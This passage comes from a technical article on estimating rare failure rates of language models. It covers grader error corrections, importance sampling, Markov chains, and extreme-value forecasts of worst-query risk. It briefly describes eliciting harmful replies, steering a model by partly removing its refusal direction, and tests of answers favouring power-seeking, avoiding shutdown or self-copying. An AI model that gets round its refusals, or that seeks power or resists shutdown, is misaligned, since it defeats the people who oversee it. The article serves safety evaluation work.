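k = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

draws per prompt, with a minimum of one. At c = 10, that is nine or ten draws if ρ is 0.1 and about 100 if ρ is 0.001. For the repeated runs of Claude Sonnet described earlier, where ρ was about 0.78, it is one or two.

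Near-duplicate prompts have much the same effect as repeats. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for groups of related questions. It also recommends resampling answers to reduce variance, but advises against changing the temperature to do so. A lower temperature would change the failure probabilities that the tester is trying to measure.

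### When most flags are false

People can't read a million completions, so testers often use a language model as the grader. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of true failures it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of acceptable completions it flags. The share of all completions it flags is

flag rate = sε + f(1 − ε)

In a million completions with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 acceptable completions. About 92% of the flags would be false, and the raw failure rate would be about 11 times the true rate, even though the grader labels 99.9% of the completions correctly. If half of the completions were failures, the same grader would produce a raw rate of about 45%, only 10% below the true rate.

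### Correcting the flag rate

Solving the equation for ε gives the correction

ε = (flag rate − f)/(s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With exact values for s and f, it recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000. In practice, the tester has to estimate f, and the correction subtracts that estimate, here 0.100%, from a flag rate of 0.109%.

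Suppose people check 10,000 acceptable completions and find that the grader flagged 10. The estimate of f is 0.1%, but its Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.048% to 0.184%. The corrected failure rate is nearly 7 in 10,000 if f is at the lower end and negative if f is at the upper end. To reduce the standard error that uncertainty in f adds to the corrected rate to a fifth of the true failure rate, people would have to check about 3 million acceptable completions. They could get the same precision by ignoring the grader and reading 250,000 randomly chosen completions themselves.

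Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the corrected rate is more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. They assume that the grader can label unlimited completions at no cost. For rare failures, their condition reduces to roughly

f < s(2s − 1)ε

At 90% sensitivity, the false-positive rate has to be below about 0.72 times the failure rate. In the example, that limit is about 7 in 100,000, but the grader's false-positive rate is 100 in 100,000.

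Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. They estimated six models' win rates, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and people's votes on 10% of the comparisons. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven graders they examined met the condition on this benchmark, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

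Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that limit into a limit on the flag rate, then lower it to allow for uncertainty in s and f. In tests on toxic comments and on replies from a small chat model, the method kept wrongful approvals near the intended 5%. With a good grader, it approved more of the models whose failure rates were below the limit than human labels alone did. The guarantee includes an error term that shrinks with the square root of the number of human-labelled failures, so it is of little use if people have found only one or two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds instead.

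### Reviewing flags and auditing the rest

Reading every flagged completion removes most false positives. In the example of a million completions, that means reading 1,090 and finding 90 failures. The other 10 failures are among the 998,910 unflagged completions and are much harder to find.

If people also read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged completions, they have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 300 missed failures in the million, or 390 failures in total. Finding one failure would raise the estimate from 90 to 190 per million, because each completion in the sample represents about 100 unflagged ones. Reading 11,090 completions chosen at random from the full million would probably turn up one failure or none. Reviewing the flagged completions therefore raises the lower limit considerably, but the upper limit still depends on how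 many unflagged completions people read.

If the grader gives scores, testers can audit more efficiently by reading a larger share of the completions just below the cut-off and weighting each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. They still need to read a random sample of the completions that look safest, because unfamiliar kinds of failure will be there. They should also be careful about changing the sampling plan as results come in, because, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes, most methods for combining human and automatic labels assume a plan chosen in advance.

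### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small set of completions with both human and grader labels and a large set with grader labels only. It measures the grader's average error on the small set and subtracts it from the flag rate on the large one:

estimate = flag rate (large set) − average of (flag − human label) (small set)

The average treats a flag or a human-labelled failure as 1 and anything else as 0. A refinement, PPI++, starts from the human labels and adjusts them by a fraction λ of the difference in flag rates:

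estimate = human failure rate (small set) + λ × [flag rate (large set) − flag rate (small set)]

It chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a poor grader gets a λ near zero and has little influence.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for both methods. In the running example, with an unlimited supply of graded completions, plain PPI has about ten times the variance of the human labels alone, because the grader's errors are about ten times as common as failures. PPI++ sets λ at about 0.08 and has a variance only about 7% lower than that of the human labels alone. If the grader's false-positive rate were 1 in 100,000, the reduction would be about 81%. A grader therefore saves substantial human work on rare failures only if its false positives are rarer than the failures.

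Chen and colleagues compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using two graders and human labels for 10% of each set. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Method | Average interval width |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |

Each set had only 41 to 49 human labels, which alone would give an ordinary interval about 0.25 wide, so the graders, which were weak on these comparisons, seem to have added little. The simulations used true rates from 10% to 90%, so the results are not direct evidence about failure rates of 1 in 10,000.

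Another option is to rule out implausible values of s and f. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate, s and f together, while keeping s and f within 75% intervals calculated from the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces variance. The paper reports a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when completions were also divided by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels. However, if the human labels include no failures, the method's starting assumption determines the interval for s. An equal-tailed interval would then run from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the example's true value of 90%.

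### Reusing a grader's error rates

Measuring a grader's sensitivity takes many failures, so a tester may use a labelled set where failures are much more common than in live traffic. Plain PPI then gives badly wrong estimates of the live failure rate, because the average error it corrects for depends on the mix of good and bad completions. If half of the labelled set were failures, the grader in the example would flag about 5 percentage points too few completions in that set. PPI would add those 5 points to the live flag rate and give an estimate of about 5%, some 500 times too high.

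The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem because s and f don't depend on how common failures are. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation that held true accuracy at 50% and varied accuracy in the labelled set from 25% to 75%, and only this correction stayed unbiased. It works only if the grader judges both sets of completions the same way.

That assumption can fail when the completions come from different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on test questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same grader error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. PPI++ with separate human labels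 for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points rather than 4.8. The grader was far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. On mathematics questions, Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind.

Such differences matter even more when failures are rare. If the false-positive rate in the running example rose from 0.10% to 0.12% with a new model, a tester who kept using the old value would calculate a failure rate of 3.2 in 10,000, even though the true rate was still 1 in 10,000. The new model would seem to fail about three times as often as the old one.

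### Moving the cut-off

The measured failure rate depends on the score at which the grader flags an output, even when the definition of a failure is fixed. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more failures.

The table assumes a true rate of 100 failures per million completions. The grader's scores for acceptable completions follow a standard normal distribution, and its scores for failures follow the same distribution shifted up by 5 standard deviations, so the grader separates the two very well.

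| Cut-off | Failures flagged (per million completions) | Acceptable completions flagged (per million completions) | Raw rate (per million completions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98 | 1,350 | 1,448 |
| 4 | 84 | 32 | 116 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.3 | 50 |

With the same grader and completions, the raw rate varies by a factor of 29 depending on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 4, the raw rate is fairly close to the true rate, but only because 32 false alarms more than offset the 16 missed failures. If the true rate fell to 10 per million, the raw rate at that cut-off would be about 40 per million. A tester who plans to review every flag can choose a low cut-off, because the review will remove the false alarms. If nobody will review the flags, a high cut-off is safer, provided the tester also estimates how many failures it misses.

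### Two published rates for the same failure

Published rates for seemingly the same failure may measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined studies of how often models comply with harmful requests. One study reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two methods of eliciting harmful replies. For the first method, it drew 392 replies to each request and graded the one a scoring model ranked most harmful, while for the second it graded a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time.

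They also sampled two Llama 2 models repeatedly on each of 100 requests. Except at the highest temperatures, the average chance that a single reply was harmful stayed at about 20%. But the share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 49 draws rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of a harmful reply instead of almost none.

Two studies can also use the same label for different kinds of prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. Answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A high rate of compliance with such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

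Using the same grader on the same prompts doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In a worked example, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each. It makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each system. If the grader catches 90% of failures, estimating that sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 35 known failures per system. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 35 in a random sample would mean reading about 350,000 completions from each system. Prompts chosen to provoke failures would supply them faster, but the grader may recognise those failures more or less reliably than the ones in ordinary use.

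## Estimating rates too low to count

When failures are rare, testers who count them directly spend nearly all their effort on acceptable completions. They can instead sample from a distribution in which failures are common and then correct for the difference. This is importance sampling, a long-established method for rare events.

### Reweighting failures from another model

Let h(y) be 1 if completion y fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability of prompt x is a sum over all completions:

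p(x) = Σ π(y|x) h(y)

Now multiply and divide each term by q(y|x), the completion's probability under a second model, called the proposal:

p(x) = Σ q(y|x) × [π(y|x)/q(y|x)] × h(y)

The new sum is an average over completions drawn from q, so a tester can estimate it by drawing k completions from q, giving each failure the weight π(y|x)/q(y|x), adding up the weights and dividing by k. The estimate is right on average for any k, provided that q can produce every failure that π can.

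Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the proposal fails 20% of the time, and the probability ratio is the same for every failure. The ratio must then be 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Among 500 samples about 100 fail, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005/500, which is 1 in 10,000. Only the number of failures varies from run to run, and the relative standard error is

√((1 − 0.2)/(0.2 × 500)) ≈ 9%

At a failure rate of 0.0001, counting failures directly in 500 completions gives a relative standard error of about 450%, and 95% of such tests would find no failures. Reducing the error to the 9% obtained at a rate of 0.2 would take about 1.25 million completions.

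In practice, the ratio varies between replies. It is a product of token ratios, so it varies more as replies get longer. Suppose that among the proposal's failures, the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 500 samples, the relative error is 9% if the ratio is constant, but it rises to 16% for 100-token replies and about 120% for 500-token replies, because a few failures account for most of the total weight.

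The ideal proposal is π restricted to its failures. Every ratio would then equal p(x), and a single draw would give the exact answer. Sampling from that distribution is generally infeasible, so testers look for a proposal close to it.

### Failures the proposal seldom writes

Suppose half of the failures in the example are instructions for making a poison, which the proposal produces 20% of the time, and the other half are invented drug doses. The original model produces invented doses in 5 of every 100,000 outputs, but the proposal produces them in only 1 of every 100,000.

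In 99.5% of runs, none of the 500 samples contains an invented dose. The estimate is then about 5 in 100,000, half the true rate, but its calculated standard error is still 9%. In the other 0.5% of runs, an invented dose turns up with a weight of 5. That one reply adds a percentage point to the estimate, making it about 100 times too high. The average over all runs is correct, but a tester makes only one run, and its estimate will usually be too low without the standard error revealing it. If invented doses made up 99% of the failures, the usual estimate would be 100 times too low with the same 9% standard error.

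High importance-sampling estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. The weights are never negative and the estimate is right on average, so it reaches 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of runs. Dividing an estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower limit on the failure rate, however poor the proposal distribution is, but no similar rule gives an upper limit.

A second estimate that rests on a different assumption is a partial safeguard. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) amplifies a model's tendency to fail until failures are common (one batch had 124 in 1,024 replies). It then extrapolates the logarithm of the failure rate along a straight line back to the original model. Importance sampling on the same batch is only a cross-check, because it can miss failures that the amplified model rarely writes. The extrapolation can also be wrong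 if the true relationship isn't a straight line. A large gap between the two estimates warns that at least one may be wrong, though agreement doesn't prove that both are right.

### A steered copy as the proposal

Angell and colleagues build the proposal by modifying the model under test. For harmful requests, they average the model's internal activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it from the activations makes the model refuse less often. For sycophancy and hallucination, they instead add a direction calculated from replies with and without the trait.

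Stronger steering produces more failures but moves the copy further from the original, which makes the ratios more variable. Two adjustments bring it closer again:

- Switching uses the steered copy for only the first tokens of a reply and the original model for the rest. Every later token then has a ratio of exactly 1. In the example of 500-token replies, steering only the first 50 tokens would cut the relative error from about 120% to 12%, if the proposal still failed 20% of the time.
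- Mixing blends the two models' probabilities at every token, with a share α from the original. No token's ratio can then exceed 1/α. These limits multiply, however, so at α = 0.5 a 20-token reply could still have a ratio of about a million.

Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, the switching point and α. They draw a batch of replies with randomly chosen settings, reweight the failures to match how often the original model would produce them, and pick the settings that make those weighted failures most probable. Scoring another combination of settings requires only one more pass over the existing replies. They do this on 10% of the requests and use the chosen settings for every request.

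They checked the results against direct counts from 10,000 completions per prompt. For harmful requests, most estimates from 1,000 samples were close to the direct counts. In the sycophancy and hallucination tests, which used 20 leading questions each, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct counting at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

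Angell and colleagues claim that their estimates match direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples (1,000 or 500 instead of 10,000). This is far below the 2,500-fold reduction in the idealised example, but the comparison could hardly have shown a larger reduction because the direct counts are noisy. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, so very different estimates would be consistent with that count.

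The comparison also excludes requests with no harmful reply in the direct count. For Olmo-3-7B, this removes about 82% of the requests and leaves about 56. It also makes accurate estimates look too low for the rarest failures that remain. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply in 10,000 draws. If it does, the directly measured rate is at least 1 in 10,000, so an accurate estimate would look at least ten times too low. The evidence for the method is therefore good at rates around 1 in 1,000 but weak below 1 in 10,000, where testers need the method most.

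For example, for one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the published estimate of the probability of a harmful reply is 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Paraphrases of the same request had estimates of 0.15% and 14%. The true probability can't be zero, because the model gives every harmful reply some probability. The steered copy probably produced no harmful replies in the case of the zero, and only harmful replies that the original model would almost never write in the case of the 5 in a trillion. Neither estimate rules out other kinds of harmful reply that are more probable.

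Steering requires access to the model's weights, so only the developer can use the method on a closed model. Importance sampling estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's replies, so the estimate still includes the grader's false positives. Angell and colleagues suggest extending the method to long reasoning and to conversations with a simulated user. The ratios would then cover much more text, which would make their variation harder to control.

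### Splitting promising openings

A tester can also use more of the computation on replies that are starting to go wrong, without changing the model's probabilities. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) use the method described earlier for steering, which copies some partial replies and drops others. Multiplying the average weights from each step gives an unbiased estimate of the target distribution's normalising constant. If the final weight is 1 for failures and 0 for everything else, that constant is p(x). A poor scorer for partial replies makes the estimate much noisier but doesn't bias it.

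Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid training such a scorer. They group partial replies by the model's own internal activations, which carry some information about how the reply will end. For example:

1. The model starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, two look risky and 98 look safe.
2. The software gives each group 50 places. It fills them by copying replies at random from within the group, so some of the safe ones disappear.
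3. Each group keeps its total weight. The 50 risky replies get 0.02/50, or 0.0004 each, and the 50 safe ones get 0.0196 each.
4. The original model continues all 100. If three risky replies end as failures and no safe one does, the estimate is 3 × 0.0004, or 0.12%.

In practice the software regroups the replies several times. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups, and report that it is more efficient than direct sampling on several safety tasks. Because all the text comes from the original model, testers can reuse the replies if they change the definition of a failure. With importance sampling, a proposal built for the old definition may produce hardly any of the new failures.

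The grouping can still miss failures. It gives the safe-looking group 50 continuations, where direct sampling would have given it 98, so failures in that group are more likely to go unseen. Each one that does appear adds 0.0196 to the estimated rate. Copies that share an opening also tend to fail together, as in sequential Monte Carlo steering.

### Markov chains of whole replies

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a method from statistical physics. They start with an ordinary completion and edit it over and over, favouring edits that make it more extreme. To push towards high values of a score φ, each step works as follows:

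1. Pick a random position in the completion and discard everything after it.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, exp(b(φ_new − φ_old))), where b is the strength of the push. Otherwise keep the old version.

At b = 0.5, an edit that lowers the score by 2 has a 37% chance of being accepted, and one that raises the score is always accepted. After enough steps, the chain visits completions in proportion to π(y|x) exp(bφ(y)), the same form as in reward-weighted sampling. The model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, so this version needs only the model's completions, not its weights.

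To correct for the push, we multiply by Z exp(−bφ(y)), where Z is an unknown normalising constant that differs with the strength of the push. Dorman and colleagues run chains at many strengths, add some direct samples, and solve for all the constants together. This works if chains at neighbouring strengths produce overlapping scores.

They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. Every completion was 100 tokens long and continued an opening about a rhinoceros in a forest. Their measure of quality was the automated readability index:

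4.71 × characters/words + 0.5 × words/sentences − 21.43

A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six and a score of 14 to a university student. For a model that writes for children, a high score is a failure, though a harmless one. Dorman and colleagues capped the score at 15, partly because the chains worked badly with extreme completions.

For comparison, they drew 4.2 million completions directly, totaling about 420 million tokens. The chains generated about 8 million completions but used a similar number of tokens, because each edit rewrote only half of the text on average. Direct sampling produced few or no completions in many score ranges in the tails. The chains gave estimates for those ranges, with much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimates, and reached densities orders of magnitude lower. They also reached further into the tails in nearly all tests on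 four other openings.

The lowest estimates have no independent confirmation because direct sampling did not reach rates that low. Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from the full chains with those from the first half of each chain, and found that some tail estimates changed by almost 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

Chains also get stuck. Under a strong push towards high scores, many ended in repetition, with a character called "Trurururu" whose name went on for dozens of syllables. Almost any edit would have lowered the score, so the chain rejected it. The researchers discarded push strengths at which parallel chains disagreed, but this check would not detect a problem if every chain got stuck in the same kind of failure and missed the rest. One proposed remedy is to let chains at different push strengths swap completions, so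 that a stuck chain can escape.

The method needs a score that changes gradually. With a yes-or-no label, nearly every edit turns one harmless reply into another, so the chain accepts it and moves at random. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother measure as a stand-in for harmfulness, such as the number of suspicious words. The chain would then seldom visit harmful replies that contain none of those words.

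### Rare outputs over random prompts

In an earlier attempt, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) took the randomness from the prompt instead of the reply. They fed random strings of tokens to three tiny models with one, two and four layers, each of which always output its most likely next token. They tried to estimate how often that would be a particular rare token, which stood in for a failure.

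They chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The reference values came from 4.3 billion random inputs per case, while each estimation method had a budget of only 65,536 runs of the model. Even the reference values were noisy at the bottom of the range, where about four occurrences give a relative error of nearly 50%. The four methods were:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) favours input tokens that raise the target's score when considered one at a time.
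- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) searches for inputs with a Markov chain, so it can pick up combinations of tokens.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's final activations on n inputs into two uncorrelated parts. It recombines them into n² artificial activations and counts how many would produce the target.
- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and reads the probability off its tail.

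Both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did better than QLD, which did better than GLD. GLD barely improved on guessing the same probability for every token. ITGIS did better than MHIS on smaller models but worse on larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because they can estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but we can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

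The ranking depends partly on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's main measure penalizes a tenfold underestimate by 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate by 1.4. It is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that triggers them. They propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

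They also propose an estimator that breaks a rare event into steps. If one in ten of the remaining cases passes each of nine successively higher thresholds, the final probability is 1 in a billion, but the tester only has to estimate rates of one in ten. The estimator works on the model's activations, using a fitted distribution that may not match the real one. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. QLD could do better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

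All these experiments use prompts of independently drawn tokens and examine only one output token. They show how estimators behave at very low rates but provide little evidence about chatbot failures.

### Sampling live traffic by risk

Most of the methods above estimate the failure probability of a chosen prompt. If, as with Lumpy, the failures come from one prompt in 10,000, the tester also has to find that prompt. Stratified sampling makes this likelier when a cheap risk score is available for all traffic. The tester divides the traffic into groups by score, grades a larger share of the risky groups, and combines the results:

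tail rate = Σ (group's share of traffic) × (failure rate in the group's sample)

Suppose a classifier puts 1% of completions in a risky group with a failure rate of 0.9%, and the other 99% fail once in 100,000. The overall failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. Grading 20,000 completions at random would find about two failures, so the estimated rate would have a relative error of 71%. Grading 10,000 from each group would find about 90 failures in the risky group and reduce the relative error to 33%. The best split, with about 23% of the 20,000 from the risky group, would reduce it only to 29%.

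The safe group limits the gain, as the unflagged completions did in the earlier audit. Even with no failures among its 10,000 graded completions, by the rule of three it could still contribute up to 3 in 10,000, which is three times the true overall rate.

Online platforms use such sampling to measure how much of what people see breaks their rules. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that draws a weighted sample every day and has a language model label it. The system then corrects for each item's chance of selection with the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which divides each label by that chance.

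*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) combines a similar design with checks on the labelling model. Its rule of thumb is to correct the reported rate once the false-positive rate is about a tenth as large, which is only 1 in 100,000 for a reported rate of 1 in 10,000. It also tracks the effective sample size, which falls when weights vary a lot. For rare failures, this figure can understate how precise the estimate is. In the example with 10,000 from each group, the usual formula gives an effective size of about 10,200, but the estimated failure rate is as precise as one from 93,000 random completions.

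Both systems measure platform content, not chatbot replies. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is closer in subject because it compares stratified and weighted sampling for estimating the failure rates of language models that work on code, but it samples from test sets, where the mix of tasks may differ from what programmers ask for. To work on a chatbot's live traffic, the method would have to score replies as well as prompts, because the same prompt can fail on one draw and pass on the next.

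## Projecting from a test set to more queries and different queries

Before release, a developer has no live traffic to sample and so has to project from a test set. This means projecting from a few prompts to many more of the same kind, and then from the test prompts to the different ones that users send.

Adding prompts of the same kind doesn't change the tail rate, but a small test can easily miss the few prompts that account for most of it. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how high failure probabilities will get as the number of prompts grows.

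### Extending the tail with a straight line

Their method needs p(x) for every test prompt, so it learns something even from prompts that never visibly fail. It converts each probability into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one in two has 0.37.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For the i-th highest of m test scores, this share is roughly i/(m + 1). Jones and colleagues plot the logarithm of the share against the score and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

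log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. To find Q, the score that one prompt in n exceeds, set the share to 1/n and solve:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The corresponding failure probability is exp(−exp(−Q)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. For the Gumbel family, the share of scores above a high score ψ is close to e^(−(ψ−μ)/σ), where μ and σ are constants. The logarithm of this share is a straight line in ψ. A model's scores are not guaranteed to belong to this family. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by analogy with the regular fall in training loss as computation increases, and otherwise rely on how well the line fits.

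As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has a failure probability above 1 in 1,000,000, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. A line through those two points gives the last three rows of the table.

| n | Failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor, here two-thirds. The line yields all three of the measures that Jones and colleagues use:

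- The forecast of worst-query risk is the probability in the table. Among 100,000 prompts, the worst should fail about 1.7% of the time.
- For behaviour frequency, the tester reads the line in the other direction and looks for the n that matches a chosen probability. In the example, one prompt in about 2.6 million fails more than 10% of the time.
- For aggregate risk, the tester simulates n prompts. Most get a failure probability from the test results, and the rarest 1/m get one from the line. In the example, a million completions, one per prompt, have about a 74% chance of including a failure.

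The line also implies a tail rate of about 1.3 in a million in this example, roughly nine-tenths of which comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000. The average of p(x) over the 1,000 test prompts would therefore usually be well below the true rate, even if the tester knew every p(x) exactly.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using 19 questions about chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit the answer. The researchers randomly split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast worst-query risk with the actual one. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

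The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when projecting from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases. For comparison, the researchers fitted a normal curve to all the scores, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −log p. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases. Ordinary prompts largely determine the shape of such a curve but carry little information about the extremes.

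The next table converts the average errors into multiplicative errors. A multiplicative error is the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast, so 2× means the forecast was either twice or half the actual value.

| Forecast quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47× | 235× |
| Behaviour frequency | 6× | 4,500× |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 test prompts) | 19× | 330× |

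An average error of 47× is surprisingly high given that 72% of forecasts were within 10×. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the typical error of the straight-line forecast about fivefold but barely improved the log-normal forecast.

These figures use two of the stand-ins for harm described earlier. Worst-query and aggregate risk are based on one particular sentence, and behaviour frequency is based on the keyword within it. A model can compute the probability of either without writing a reply, which made it practical to use so many prompts, but a user could get the same information in other words.

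In a smaller experiment that was closer to ordinary use, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 100 or 500 free-form replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and a reply counted as a failure if the keyword appeared anywhere in it. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the highest probability in deployment would be the same as in the test. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three-quarters of the time. Part of this accuracy is due to the high probabilities involved, since a forecast of 50% can be too low by at most a factor of two.

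Another experiment used about 100,000 harmless-looking sets of system instructions, written by Claude, of the kind an operator might use to turn a model into a sales or medical assistant. Under these instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Where no instructions in the test had raised that probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

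All these experiments drew the test prompts and the deployment prompts from the same pool, so they tested only the change of scale. In the worst-query experiments, the deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 3 billion messages a day means extrapolating by a factor of 3 million.

### Why the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, traced the forecast's error to three sources.

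One source of error is chance. The tester knows the rank of each test score but has to estimate how rare that score is in the whole population. On average, the top scores are rarer than their ranks suggest, and with ten points this tilts the line towards forecasts that are too high. This is consistent with only 34% of the worst-query forecasts being too low.

The second source is curvature. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the straight line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. For example, it is too high when the score has a ceiling, because the line keeps rising after the real scores level off.

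The third is a rare kind of prompt that the test doesn't contain. If this kind makes up a share s of all prompts, the chance that m test prompts include none and n deployment prompts include at least one is

(1 − s)^m × [1 − (1 − s)^n]

With s at 1 in 10,000, m at 1,000 and n at 100,000, this is about 90%. The ten highest test scores then come only from the common prompts, so fitting a better curve to them wouldn't help.

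Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real people's prompts that were marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. WildChat's users got free access to the models in exchange for their data. Schwarzer and Niekum counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest failure probability was too low for all eleven open models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen because its error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though the simulated deployment was only eight times the size of the test. Test and deployment prompts again came from the same source, so a change in users can't explain these errors.

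The proposed remedy is to train the model until the line fits. In a small model instructed to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen. The training needs a safeguard because a model can become more predictable by failing more often. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

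### New wordings of the same requests

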